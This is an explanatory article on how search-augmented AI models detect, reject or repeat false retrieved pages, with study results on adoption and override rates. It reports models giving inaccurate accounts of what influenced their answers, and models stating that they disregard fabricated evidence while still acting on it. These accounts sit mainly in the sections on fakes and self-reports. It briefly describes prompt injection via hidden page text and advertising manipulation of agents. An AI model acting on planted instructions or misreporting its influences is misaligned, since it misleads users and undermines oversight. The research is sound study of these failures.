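# How well language models detect and reject false retrieved evidence, and what this means for misinformation from search-augmented assistants

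## How a search-augmented assistant uses what it finds

A search-augmented assistant is a language model that searches the web, or another collection of documents, and writes its answer from what it finds. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do this when a question calls for it, and so do the AI summaries at the top of many search pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, call Google's summaries arguably the most widely encountered use of generative AI, with more than 2 billion users by Google's count. A traditional search engine returns a list of links and leaves the reader to choose which ones to trust. An assistant makes most of those choices before the reader sees its answer, which is a single piece of prose, and some of the pages it draws on are false.

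### Parametric knowledge and the reason for searching

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets them by making the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and the parameters come to store a good deal of factual information in the process. What the model can state from its parameters, without looking anything up, is called its parametric knowledge. This knowledge doesn't include events after the training cutoff, the date when the training text ends, and it is also patchy on obscure subjects. When asked about either, the model may still give a fluent answer that contains an invented fact, an error researchers call hallucination.

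Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, proposed a remedy and gave it its name. Language models of the time, they observed, could not easily expand or revise what they had stored, and could not readily show where an answer came from. They therefore joined a small language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. For each question a component called the retriever picked out the passages closest to it, typically five or ten, and the language model wrote an answer with those passages in view. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over the retrieved passages z:

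p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is how strongly the retriever links a passage to the question, and the second is how likely the model is to write a given answer after reading that passage. Training on questions with known answers pushed the retriever towards passages that helped the model produce those answers, so the first factor also reflects how useful a passage is. The formula has no term for whether a passage is true.

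In a comparison of 452 pairs of generated quiz questions, human judges found the retrieval system more factual in 42.7% of cases and the same language model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%. In another experiment, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each post, using a copy of Wikipedia from one date or the other. The system answered about 70% correctly when the copy matched the date in question, but it got only 4% of the 2018 leaders right with the 2016 copy. The researchers presented this as an advantage, since an operator can update the system by replacing its documents, without retraining. But a system that follows its documents this closely will also repeat their errors, and the researchers acknowledge in the same paper that Wikipedia or any other source "will probably never be entirely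 factual".

The case for retrieval has changed little since then. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) still justifies it as a way to answer questions beyond the training data, and lists storage and computing costs as its drawbacks.

### From question to answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, shows step by step how a current system answers a question about when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born.

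The model first decides whether to search. Anthropic's listed occasions for searching include recent events, current prices, and facts about people or organizations that may have changed. Claude normally answers directly when asked about established facts, mathematics and the fundamentals of science. Models therefore tend to search when they have the least relevant knowledge from training, and so the least to compare a page with.

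Next the model writes a query, in this case "claude shannon birth date". Some systems write several at once, which Google calls "query fan-out" in its advice to website owners. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals", among other things. The model's wording of these queries, which the user didn't type, helps determine which pages the search returns.

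The search engine returns a ranked list of results, each usually with a title, a web address and a snippet (the short extract shown under a link on a search page). Anthropic's tool also gives the date the site was last updated. The model may then open some of the pages, though some systems answer from the snippets alone. The returned text goes into the model's context, which is everything it has in view while it writes, including the user's question and the developer's instructions. Any page, passage or snippet added this way is a retrieved document. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can first write code to filter the results so that only the relevant parts enter its context. The model can repeat the cycle, typically running one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison.

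Finally, the model writes its answer and attaches citations. In the example, Claude replies that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and includes a link to Wikipedia and an extract of up to 150 characters from the page. The extract contains the date but ends before any mention of Petoskey, so a reader would have to open the page to confirm the birthplace.

Users can't rely on the ordinary search results to see which sources an assistant used. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of links for the same search. Search engines try to rank reliable pages higher and block spam, which removes many false pages before a model receives them. But no step between the query and the citation requires checking whether the remaining pages are true.

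### Four ways an answer can go wrong

A search-augmented assistant can still hallucinate, making a false claim that no retrieved document supports, even though retrieval is meant to prevent this. Google's explainer *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) says AI Overviews generally avoid hallucination because Google designed them to show only information that good web results support.

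An assistant may also misreport a page that is accurate. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues submitted 55,393 trending searches to Google and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. Another language model split the overviews into single factual claims and checked each claim against the text of all the pages that overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. Most of these, 7.0% of all claims, appeared in none of the cited pages. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the cited page described a flight around it without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. Human annotators rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

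Of the claims counted in the 11% figure, only the contradicted ones are clear cases of misreporting. A claim that no cited page contains may be invented, but it may also be a true statement from the model's parametric knowledge, or come from a page that the system read but did not cite. The researchers could not collect the text of social media and video pages, and they calculate that the rate would fall to roughly 5.3% if every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a page had been supported there. Weather forecasts and school closings had often changed by the time the researchers' software fetched the page. Google, replying to the study in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), pointed out that overviews sometimes draw on multiple pages. This could explain unsupported claims only if the additional pages went uncited, because the comparison already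 covered all the cited ones.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 AI Overviews on medical questions and found that the cited text failed to support 52.9% of the 12,175 statements it could score. Xu and colleagues found that only about 5% of health claims were unsupported. The two studies used different questions and different automatic checkers, and a claim is more likely to count as supported when checked against all of an overview's sources than against its own citation alone. Because the results differ tenfold, neither figure can be taken as the error rate of AI Overviews in general.

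A rarer failure is prompt injection, in which someone deliberately puts an instruction to the model in a page. A shop might, for instance, hide an instruction to recommend its product in white text on a white background. The model may follow the instruction because it receives the page and the user's request as one stream of text. The attack doesn't require a false statement of fact, and a model that ignored every such instruction could still repeat a wrong date from the same page.

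The remaining error is the faithful repetition of a false page. The model reads the page correctly, summarizes it fairly and cites it properly, but the answer is wrong because the page is. False retrieved evidence is a retrieved document whose claim on the point in question is untrue when the question is asked. Repeating it is the error that models would avoid if they were better at rejecting false sources. This error can occur together with the others. For example, *Incident 1644* in the AI Incident Database describes an answer from the search engine DuckDuckGo that reportedly stated that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The answer cited a false news article and an unrelated ABC News report.

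### Where false pages come from

Many pages are false without anyone intending it, either because the writer made a mistake or because the facts changed after publication. Even if every article in the 2016 copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues used had been accurate at the time, the system would still have named the wrong leaders for 2018.

A search-augmented assistant can present satire as fact. In 2020 the journalist Ben Black published an April Fools' story on a community news site in Wales that Guinness World Records had recognized Cwmbran for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. Black marked it as a joke the same afternoon, but by the next day a larger news site had copied it, and that copy stayed up. Five years later, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*, Google's AI Overview was presenting the record as real, and so was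 a website for learner drivers. Black's label did not stop the story from spreading, and once other sites had repeated it in earnest, several pages supported the false claim.

Commercial fakery can be harder to recognize. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, a company that exists on paper. The site advertised more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage across six hubs. Elliott had spent weeks investigating the businessman behind the company, who appeared to be struggling to finance a single refinery. The phone numbers listed online for the company also belonged to a baklava caterer and an OB-GYN office, among others. Google's AI Overview nevertheless repeated claims from the site. Content farms, which publish in bulk to attract search traffic, are another source of false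 material. The Columbia Journalism Review found one that ran invented quotations about American public opinion under the name of the broadcaster Christiane Amanpour.

Governments and their allies plant false pages too. NPR's test included a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France after medical treatment there. The claim appeared in a video impersonating the French magazine Le Point, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media spread it. Meta AI then repeated the claim and attributed it to Le Point, which had never published it.

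Machine-written text adds to the supply of all of these. NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has increased its output as propagandists turn to generative AI. Elliott says fakes that once took considerable effort can now appear almost instantly.

An outdated page may show its date and a joke may be labelled as one, but a fabricated company profile can look exactly like a real one, and there may be no other page on the company to compare it with. A data void is a subject on which searches return so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate. Google acknowledges this problem in its explainer and says it has made changes that keep AI Overviews from appearing on such searches.

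### Why faithfulness does not teach doubt

An answer is faithful if the document it draws on supports it, whether or not the answer is true. Oumi, an AI company, measured both faithfulness and correctness on 1,609 factual questions put to AI Overviews. About 91% of the overviews gave the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their cited sources. The support test was stricter because it covered every claim in the overview, while the correctness test covered only the answer to the question. Even so, about half of the overviews were correct without being fully faithful. False retrieved evidence produces the reverse, an answer that is faithful but wrong, which Xu and colleagues would have counted as supported.

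Developers have a practical reason to train for faithfulness. Checking it takes only two texts, the answer and the document, and another model can do the comparison. Checking truth takes someone who already has the right answer. Suppose that a developer rewards a model during training on one standard or the other:

| Retrieved page | What the answer does | Reward for faithfulness | Reward for truth |
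|---|---|---|---|
| True | Repeats the page | Yes | Yes |
| True | Contradicts the page | No | No |
| False | Repeats the page | Yes | No |
| False | Corrects the page | No | Yes |

When a page is true, rewarding a model for faithfulness to the page teaches the same behavior as rewarding it for truth. When the page is false, the two rewards teach opposite behavior, because rewarding faithfulness discourages the model from correcting the page. Rewarding truth helps only if the training material includes enough false pages. If 2 pages in 100 are false, a model that repeats everything it reads still gets 98% of the available reward, and a model that doubts pages too readily will get less.

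According to Google's explainer, the company trains AI Mode, its conversational search feature, by rewarding statements that are more likely to be accurate and "also backed up by inputs". Only the accuracy requirement could in principle teach the model to resist a false page, because a false claim repeated from that page is still backed up by an input. Google does not explain how the reward treats false inputs.

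One reason not to train away a model's deference to retrieved pages is that its parametric knowledge stops at the training cutoff. If a page correctly reports a new president, the model has to accept the page over its parametric knowledge for the search to be useful. But a false report of a new president contradicts the same knowledge, and a model that has learned only to follow its sources will accept both reports.

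## Detecting, rejecting and reporting a false document

Suppose an assistant retrieves a false report of a new president. The model may be able to tell that the report is false, may still name the right president in its answer, and may warn the user. It can do any one of these without the others.

A model detects a false document if, when asked, it correctly judges that the document's claim is false or unreliable. It rejects the document if it gives the same answer it would have given without it. It reports the document if it tells the user about the problem, and an answer that tells the user the claim is false is called a debunk. A model may also abstain, or decline to answer. Abstaining keeps the false claim from the user, but it doesn't count as rejection if the model would have answered correctly without the document.

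### How the abilities come apart

A model can detect an error without rejecting or reporting it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models search the web and altered the results before the models read them. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes questioned an altered result and even stated the correct value, but then gave the user the false value, rarely with any warning.

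The task may partly explain this silence. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) compares how models respond to a false statement on its own and to the same statement inside a routine task. Models often corrected the isolated statement but completed the task without comment. The task came with an instruction that discouraged unsolicited remarks, so the models were partly doing as they were told. But users and developers often give similar instructions when they ask for a short summary or a fixed format.

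Rejection can also happen without detection. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked each of four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions about recent news, each altered to assume a false detail. The researchers counted "insufficient information to answer" as the correct response. Grok 4 responded correctly to 70 questions but flagged the false detail in only 59, so it got at least 11 right without showing that it had noticed the false detail. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged the false detail in 78 questions but responded correctly to only 46, so at least 32 times it noticed the problem and still chose a wrong option. The false details came from the user's question, not a retrieved page, and the comparison covers only four models.

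An assistant can easily report a false document without detecting that it is false. If it ends every answer with a warning that web pages may be unreliable, it will warn users about a false page without having judged it. It will give the same warning about true pages, so the warning won't help users tell which pages are false.

A model can abstain even when the retrieved passage is true. *FutureBench* (2026) describes how OpenAI's o4-mini answered one question, once with a true passage and once with a false one. In the baseline condition, the model answered correctly both times. In a second condition, called Verify, it abstained after reading the true passage and gave the false answer after reading the false one.

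### What the common measures count

Researchers use several measures of how far false documents affect a model:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Adoption rate | answers that state the false document's claim ÷ cases in which the model received the document |
| Override rate | correct answers that turn wrong once the model receives the false document ÷ questions answered correctly without search |
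| Attack success rate | answers that endorse what a planted document was written to promote ÷ all test cases |
| False rejection rate | true documents that the model dismisses ÷ true documents that it receives |
| Belief shift | the model's rating of a claim with the document − its rating without the document |

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without search. When a researcher then supplies a false page with each question, 40 of the 100 answers repeat the page's false claim, and 28 of the 80 originally correct answers become wrong. The adoption rate is 40%, and the override rate is 28/80, or 35%.

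The adoption rate does not show how many correct answers the false pages displaced. The model could not answer 20 of the questions by itself. At most 20 of the 40 adopted claims can come from those questions, so between 20 and 28 of them replaced a correct answer. If the number is 28, the model adopted the false claim on 12 of the 20 questions it could not answer (60%). If it is 20, the model adopted the false claim on all 20 of those questions, and another 8 correct answers were lost in some other way, perhaps because the model abstained.

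The override rate leaves out questions the model could not answer without help, which are the ones people most need a search for. It also depends on which wrong answers count. Yang and colleagues count only switches to the planted answer. The "misleading rate" in *RAG-Stress* (2026) does the same, but also excludes answers that contain both the planted answer and the correct one. Under Yang and colleagues' rule, the override rate in the example could be anywhere from 25% to 35%. When they altered search results to give a plausible wrong answer, the 14 models had an average adoption rate of 68.0% and an average override rate, under the same rule, of 56.4%.

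The gap between the two measures can be wider. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave models multiple-choice questions with a one-line claim that an expert, a majority, a student or another AI had picked a certain wrong option. GPT-5.4 chose that option 21.4% of the time overall, but 10.1% of the time on questions it had answered correctly without the claim. The higher figure includes errors that GPT-5.4 might have made anyway. Even the lower figure may include some noise, since a correct first answer can be a lucky guess and a model may change its answer when asked again. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by counting a question as known only if the model answers it correctly in at least two of three attempts.

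Both rates also depend on how we count answers that give both the true and the false value. Such an answer may be debunking the false value, or the model may have failed to choose between the two. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models that answered from a store of notes shared between AI agents. When one true and one false note were visible, 24 of 160 answers (15%) gave only the false value, and another 46 gave both. Counting those 46 as adoption would raise the adoption rate to about 44%.

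An attack success rate depends on both the search engine and the model. If a planted page reaches the model in half of all tests and the model endorses its message in 40% of those, the attack success rate is 20%. A better search engine could halve that figure without any change in the model. An attack also counts as a failure if the planted page changes the answer in a way the attacker did not want.

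A false rejection rate is needed alongside these measures because a model that rejected every document would have an adoption rate of zero. But this rate counts rejecting a page the model didn't need the same as rejecting the only page with the answer, which is much worse for the user.

Measuring a model's belief shift can reveal an influence too small to change its answer. Suppose a model rates the probability of a false claim at 10% before reading a page and 45% afterwards. It would still call the claim unlikely, despite the large shift. A move from 45% to 55% is much smaller but would reverse the verdict. Researchers have used such ratings to study fabricated evidence, but a model's actions may not match its ratings. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) therefore defines belief shift both as a change in what the model states and as a change in the action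 it chooses.

### Recognizing a fake and acting on it anyway

The fullest evidence that models can detect a false document without rejecting it comes from *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026), a study of advertising aimed at AI agents, models that carry out tasks for a user. The researchers asked models to rank seven real listings from best to worst for a user. The listings were for beauty products, supplements, jobs and holiday rentals. In each test, the researchers added a sentence to one listing saying that the product, job or rental did not involve an ingredient or contract term that they had invented. A simulated search result then falsely described the invented ingredient or term as harmful. They tested a flagship model and a cheaper one from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

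The main outcome was how often the altered listing ranked among the top two. In a random order this would happen 29% of the time. These are the pooled results when the altered listing stood in the middle of the list:

| Category | Added sentence alone | With the false search result | With the same false text supplied by the user before the listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 39% | 56% | 100% |
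| Job postings | 40% | 50% | 93% |
| Holiday rentals | 41% | 46% | 71% |
| Supplements | 23% | 35% | 99% |

The false search result raised the listing's chances by 5 to 17 percentage points compared with the added sentence alone, although the 5-point difference for rentals is within the margin of error. The same text had a far larger effect when it appeared to come from the user. Davidson and colleagues attribute some of this difference to training models to give less weight to search results than to what users tell them. Position probably matters too, because the user's text came before the listings and the search result after them. When the user's text also came after the listings, it had less effect on most models in at least one category.

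The effect differed between models, which the pooled figures don't show. The false search result improved the listing's position in most categories for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the GPT-5.4, Grok and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite models, the listing tended to rank no higher than it had without any alteration, and sometimes ranked lower. When the simulated search returned nothing, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the listing about where they had originally, which shows that the false text caused the improvement. Setting the models to reason for longer made little difference.

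Davidson and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the invented thing was real, in 50 trials for each model and category. When the models saw only the added sentence, most called the thing fake in 62% to 95% of trials. When they also saw the search result, five of the eight called the thing fake almost every time. Seven of the eight judged the search result itself fabricated in at least 98% of trials. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on both questions, yet the same material changed their rankings.

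The models rarely raised these doubts while they were ranking. Opus 4.8 did so most often, but it identified an attempt at manipulation in only 6% to 10% of its explanations after reading the search result. In one, it told the user that the search result appeared to be fabricated and that it would disregard it. It then ranked the listing second, although it had ranked the same listing fifth without the added sentence. If the false text caused the change, the model detected and reported that text without rejecting it. A single pair of rankings can't establish this, because a model may rank the same listings differently from one run to the next. Across the study, however, explanations that mentioned the invented thing implied a change in ranking that disagreed with the actual change about 30% of the time.

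The high detection scores probably came partly from a tendency to call unfamiliar things fake, which would also lead a model to dismiss a real new ingredient or law. The researchers asked the models whether each thing was real or appeared "fabricated or made up", and this wording may have made them more likely to answer that it was fake. That was always the correct answer in these trials, so a model that called every unfamiliar term fake would have scored perfectly. The researchers therefore also had the models rate real and invented things together, and measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen real thing as more real than a randomly chosen invented one (50% is chance). The models scored at least 98% for things that people had known about for decades, 66% to 93% for things that became public in 2023, and only 56% to 71% for things that first appeared after the models' training.

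Some models that withstood the false search result did not reject it. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite accepted that the invented ingredient could damage the liver, but moved the supplement advertised as free of it from fifth place to last because mentioning the ingredient might alarm customers. Five models sometimes misread the rental listings and took the invented contract term for a protection that the tenant would lose. These cases would count as resistance in an attack success rate, even though the false text may have changed the ranking. The GPT-5.4 models mostly left the invented thing out of their explanations, so readers of those explanations would not have learned that the search had returned something false.

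The researchers supplied the search result themselves, so the study does not show how often a real search would return a planted page. In separate tests, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were most affected by the false result, were also very likely to search for the invented thing.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) suggests how a model could recognize something false without rejecting it. In four small models (1 to 9 billion parameters), it found a pattern of internal activity that perfectly distinguished real names from invented ones. Strengthening that pattern hardly changed whether the models refused to answer. A different pattern controlled refusal, and it was poor at distinguishing real names from invented ones. The experiment did not involve retrieved documents, and much larger models may work differently.

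### Whether a model can say what moved it

Users could discount a bad source more easily if an assistant listed the sources that had changed its answer. Citations don't do this, because a model can cite a page for a claim it would have made anyway. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can identify the information that changed their answers. They gave eleven leading models a question along with an answer suggested by the user, and instructed the models to end by listing any information their answer depended on. They then removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times.

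The researchers called a suggestion influential if the model gave the suggested answer at first, but at most once in the four attempts without the suggestion. They called it non-influential if the model did not give the suggested answer at first, or gave it at least three times without the suggestion. They left out cases where the model gave it exactly twice without the suggestion.

On 1,708 questions, nine of the eleven models credited between 1% and 31% of influential suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% and GPT-6.1-sol 17%. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that had made no difference, so a user could conclude very little from its statements. GPT-5.5 did best, crediting 55% of influential suggestions and 23% of the others. Zhou and colleagues score each model by averaging the share of influential suggestions it credits and the share of non-influential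 ones it leaves out. Guessing would score 50%, and the eleven models scored 50% to 66%.

These results concern suggestions from users, and people may expect a model to treat a retrieved page differently. The study tested search results only on smaller open models, which tended to name them as an influence too often. Qwen3-8B, for example, said a simulated search result had influenced its answer in 94% of the cases where it had and in 49% of those where it had not.

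Training can improve such statements. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own answers, after correcting the final line of each to say what had actually influenced it. The model's score for user suggestions rose from 49% to 86%. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, it scored 74% there but only 50% in the final answer, which is the part a user reads. Better reporting did not make the model better at rejecting wrong suggestions, which overturned 19% of its correct answers on a separate set of questions before the training and 18% afterwards.

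### Hard cases for the definition

All of these measures depend on someone being able to tell which documents are false, meaning untrue on the relevant point when the question is asked. Some documents are hard to classify by this definition.

Whether a document is false depends on the question as well as the document. An old page naming Olaf Scholz as German chancellor is false evidence about who holds the post now, but good evidence about who held it in 2024. Yang and colleagues included outdated facts like this among their plausible wrong answers, so their adoption rate of 68.0% partly measures how often models accept outdated information.

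An assistant should not repeat the answer on a page that is outdated or fabricated, but it should tell the user which of the two problems the page has. An outdated page may come from an excellent source, and a user who is told only that the page is false may distrust that source for no reason. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) treats outdated information and misinformation as separate categories when it classifies disagreements between search results.

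If experts disagree about a claim, there may be no settled truth for a document to contradict. In that case, a page that argues for one side is not false evidence under the definition, but a page stating that all experts agree is. The assistant should tell the user about the disagreement rather than reject either side. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, given no special guidance, handled conflicting opinions correctly in only 36.2% of cases. It succeeded in 74.2% of cases involving outdated information or misinformation, where it had to pick the correct claim. Telling the model what kind of conflict it faced raised its score on conflicting opinions to 87.9%. The model could evidently describe a disagreement, but it often failed to recognize when it should.

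A true page can also lead to a false answer if it answers a slightly different question. Someone might ask which film won an Oscar for Best Picture, and the assistant might find an accurate page about the film that the presenters first announced by mistake. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this by rewriting questions so that each new version resembled the original but had a different answer. They added accurate documents about the new versions to the search results, then asked three models 100 of the original questions from each of four test collections.

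Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points over the 12 pairs of model and collection. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for web research, had the largest fall, 17.3 points, from 69.3% to 52.0% on a collection called xbench. Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 points on the same questions. In a sample of 100 runs for each model, the added documents appeared in every set of search results, but Tongyi opened at least one of them in 74 runs and Gemini in 2. In all 12 pairs, the model sometimes gave the answer to the neighboring question, and Tongyi did so in 27.0% of its runs on xbench. Accurate documents about a neighboring question can also help. Gemini's score on another collection rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it used the neighboring answer as a clue to the right one.

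The documents in this experiment contained no false claims, so a model that detected false evidence perfectly would have accepted all of them. The same mistake also happens when nobody has planted a document. In their main test of chatbots on unaltered news questions, Suzgun and colleagues attributed over 70% of errors to the search step, where the chatbot either found nothing relevant or relied on the wrong page, often one on a closely related subject.

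Avoiding this error requires comparing the document with the exact wording of the question. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep track of the original question's conditions and to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The share of responses that answered the neighboring question instead fell from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, still more than ten points below accuracy without them.

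## Checking a document against the model's own knowledge

A model can first compare a retrieved document with its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. If a page names Albert II as the first animal to orbit the Earth, and the model learned that it was Laika, researchers call the disagreement a knowledge conflict. The model can't tell from the conflict alone whether the page or its own knowledge is wrong, so it still has to decide how far to trust each.

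Probability theory offers a standard for that decision. Suppose a model gives answer A a 90% chance of being right and answer B a 5% chance, and then reads a page that states B. Suppose also that such a page would state B 95% of the time if B were true, and 2.5% of the time if A were true. Then:

odds of A over B after reading = (90 / 5) × (2.5 / 95) ≈ 0.47

B is now about twice as likely as A, so the model should change its answer even though it was 90% sure. If it had given B only a 0.1% chance at the start, the odds would still favor A by about 24 to 1, and it should ignore the page. The right decision therefore depends on how sure the model was, how unlikely it considered the page's answer, and how reliable such pages are. Models respond to their own certainty and to how implausible a claim is, but they also respond to how persuasively a false page is written, which has little to do with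 whether its claims are true.

### Early experiments

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues studied these conflicts in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) by taking passages that contained the answer to a question and replacing the answer with a different name. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie, Zhang and colleagues seemed to find the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024). When models saw only a fluent passage supporting a different answer from their own, they accepted the passage's answer about 96% of the time.

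Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the documents were written. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage describing the original person or place, and a model can detect the mismatch. A passage written from the start to support the false answer has no such mismatch.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, also 2024) tested how often models follow an incorrect document when their own answer was correct. According to Yang and colleagues, it related this to the size of the document's error and how confident the model was beforehand. All three early studies put the document directly in the prompt. Later researchers let models run their own searches, tested pages that people had published, and found that the same model may rely on its memory or the document depending on how a question is worded.

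### Plausible and implausible falsehoods

Yang and colleagues, whose September 2026 study supplied the average adoption and override rates given earlier, tested how much the false value itself matters. They used 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a collection that labels each answer by how quickly it changes. The models wrote their own queries to a real search service, which returned up to five results at a time. Another model then rewrote these results to support a false answer. The researchers prepared three false answers to each question:

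| False answer | Example for "Who is the German chancellor?" | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible: once true, or easy to confuse with the truth | Olaf Scholz | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Invented: a fictitious name or an absurd number | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Unrelated: the correct answer to a different question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |

These are averages over 14 models. The models were much better at rejecting implausible answers, so checking against memory has an effect. But the check was far from reliable even in easy cases, since more than one answer in ten repeated a value that did not fit the question at all.

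Some of the plausible answers may have come from the model's outdated memory. The override rate, which largely excludes these, was still above 50%. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched their answer to Albert II, a monkey that had flown into space without reaching orbit.

The override rate ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Reasoning before answering seems to help. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B had an override rate of 38.5%, compared with 75.2% for the non-reasoning version. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the rates were 44.1% and 66.4%.

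The researchers could read the full reasoning of these two Qwen models. When the smaller model repeated a plausible false answer, its final reasoning had mentioned some conflict 50% of the time and the correct answer 18% of the time. For the larger model, the figures were 59% and 29%. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, warned the user in 53% of the search answers that repeated a false value, but none of the other 13 models did so in much more than 10%.

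The researchers used arithmetic problems because they could control the size of the error exactly. They gave the models a code-running tool and altered the numbers it returned. Models adopted the wrong result 56.3% of the time when it had the right sign, but 14.7% of the time when the sign was also wrong, which is easier to spot. The models solved 85.3% of the problems without the tool, so lack of ability doesn't explain these errors.

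Six of the models also received the same false results in the user's message, with no tool available. They adopted 1.8% of the wrong calculations, compared with 40.2% when the tool returned them. For search results, the rates were similar (77.4% and 75.4%). A model can redo a calculation it doubts, but to check a fact it can only consult its memory again or look for another source.

Errors also add up when a task combines several tools. In one test, six models had to look up a fact about a book and then use it in a calculation. They got 98.4% of these tasks right when the search and code tools both returned correct results, and 19.8% when both returned plausible errors.

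### Leading models on 90 questions

The 14 models in the main experiment were mostly small or inexpensive. Yang and colleagues therefore tested four leading commercial models on 90 of the search questions, using only the plausible false answers:

| Model | Correct without search | Questions on which it received the false answer | Adoption rate (95% interval) | Override rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
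| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 75 | 52.0% (41–63%) | 36.5% (24–50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 54 | 59.3% (46–72%) | 33.3% (14–55%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 65 | 49.2% (38–62%) | 40.0% (26–54%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 90 | 48.9% (39–59%) | 34.9% (24–47%) |

The adoption rates are based on different numbers of questions, because the models could choose not to search, and a model that answered from memory did not receive the altered results. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest adoption rate, repeating the false answer on 32 of the 54 questions where it received one. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate but gave more false answers in total, because it received one on all 90 questions and repeated it on 44.

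The override rates are based on even fewer questions, because they count only those the model had also answered correctly without search. Grok had 63 such questions and lost the correct answer on 22; the other models had fewer. These small samples make the intervals wide, especially for Sonnet, whose true override rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in seven to more than half. All the intervals overlap, so the test can't rank the four models. Each model also answered each question only once without search, so this test lacked the main experiment's safeguard against lucky guesses.

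Even so, the results show that leading models do not reliably reject false documents that contradict their own knowledge. The lower end of every adoption interval is above 37%. The leading models' override rates are lower than the 56.4% average for the other 14 models, although the choice of questions could explain part of this difference.

### How sure the model is

A model should be harder to mislead about facts it has learned well. Jeripity Venkata tested this with 450 questions on subjects ranging from obscure to famous, using monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each subject appeared in training data.

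In the simplest test, each model read one false sentence before the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. How famous the subject was made little difference for four of the five models. In another test, each model first answered from memory and then received the same sentence with a note that a new source disagreed. Claude accepted the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%.

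Once the models had committed to an answer, all five were less likely to accept the false answer when the subject was more famous. Each 2.7-fold increase in page views (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) reduced the odds of accepting it by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false answer 84.6% of the time for the least-viewed third of subjects and 53.8% for the most-viewed third.

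Most of these acceptance rates are higher than the 68.0% average in Yang and colleagues' search test, but accepting the false sentence didn't always mean abandoning correct knowledge. The experiment included questions that a model had answered wrongly at first, which are probably more common for obscure subjects. Someone who states a fact and then asks about it may also want an answer based on that statement. When instructed to use their own knowledge, the models followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

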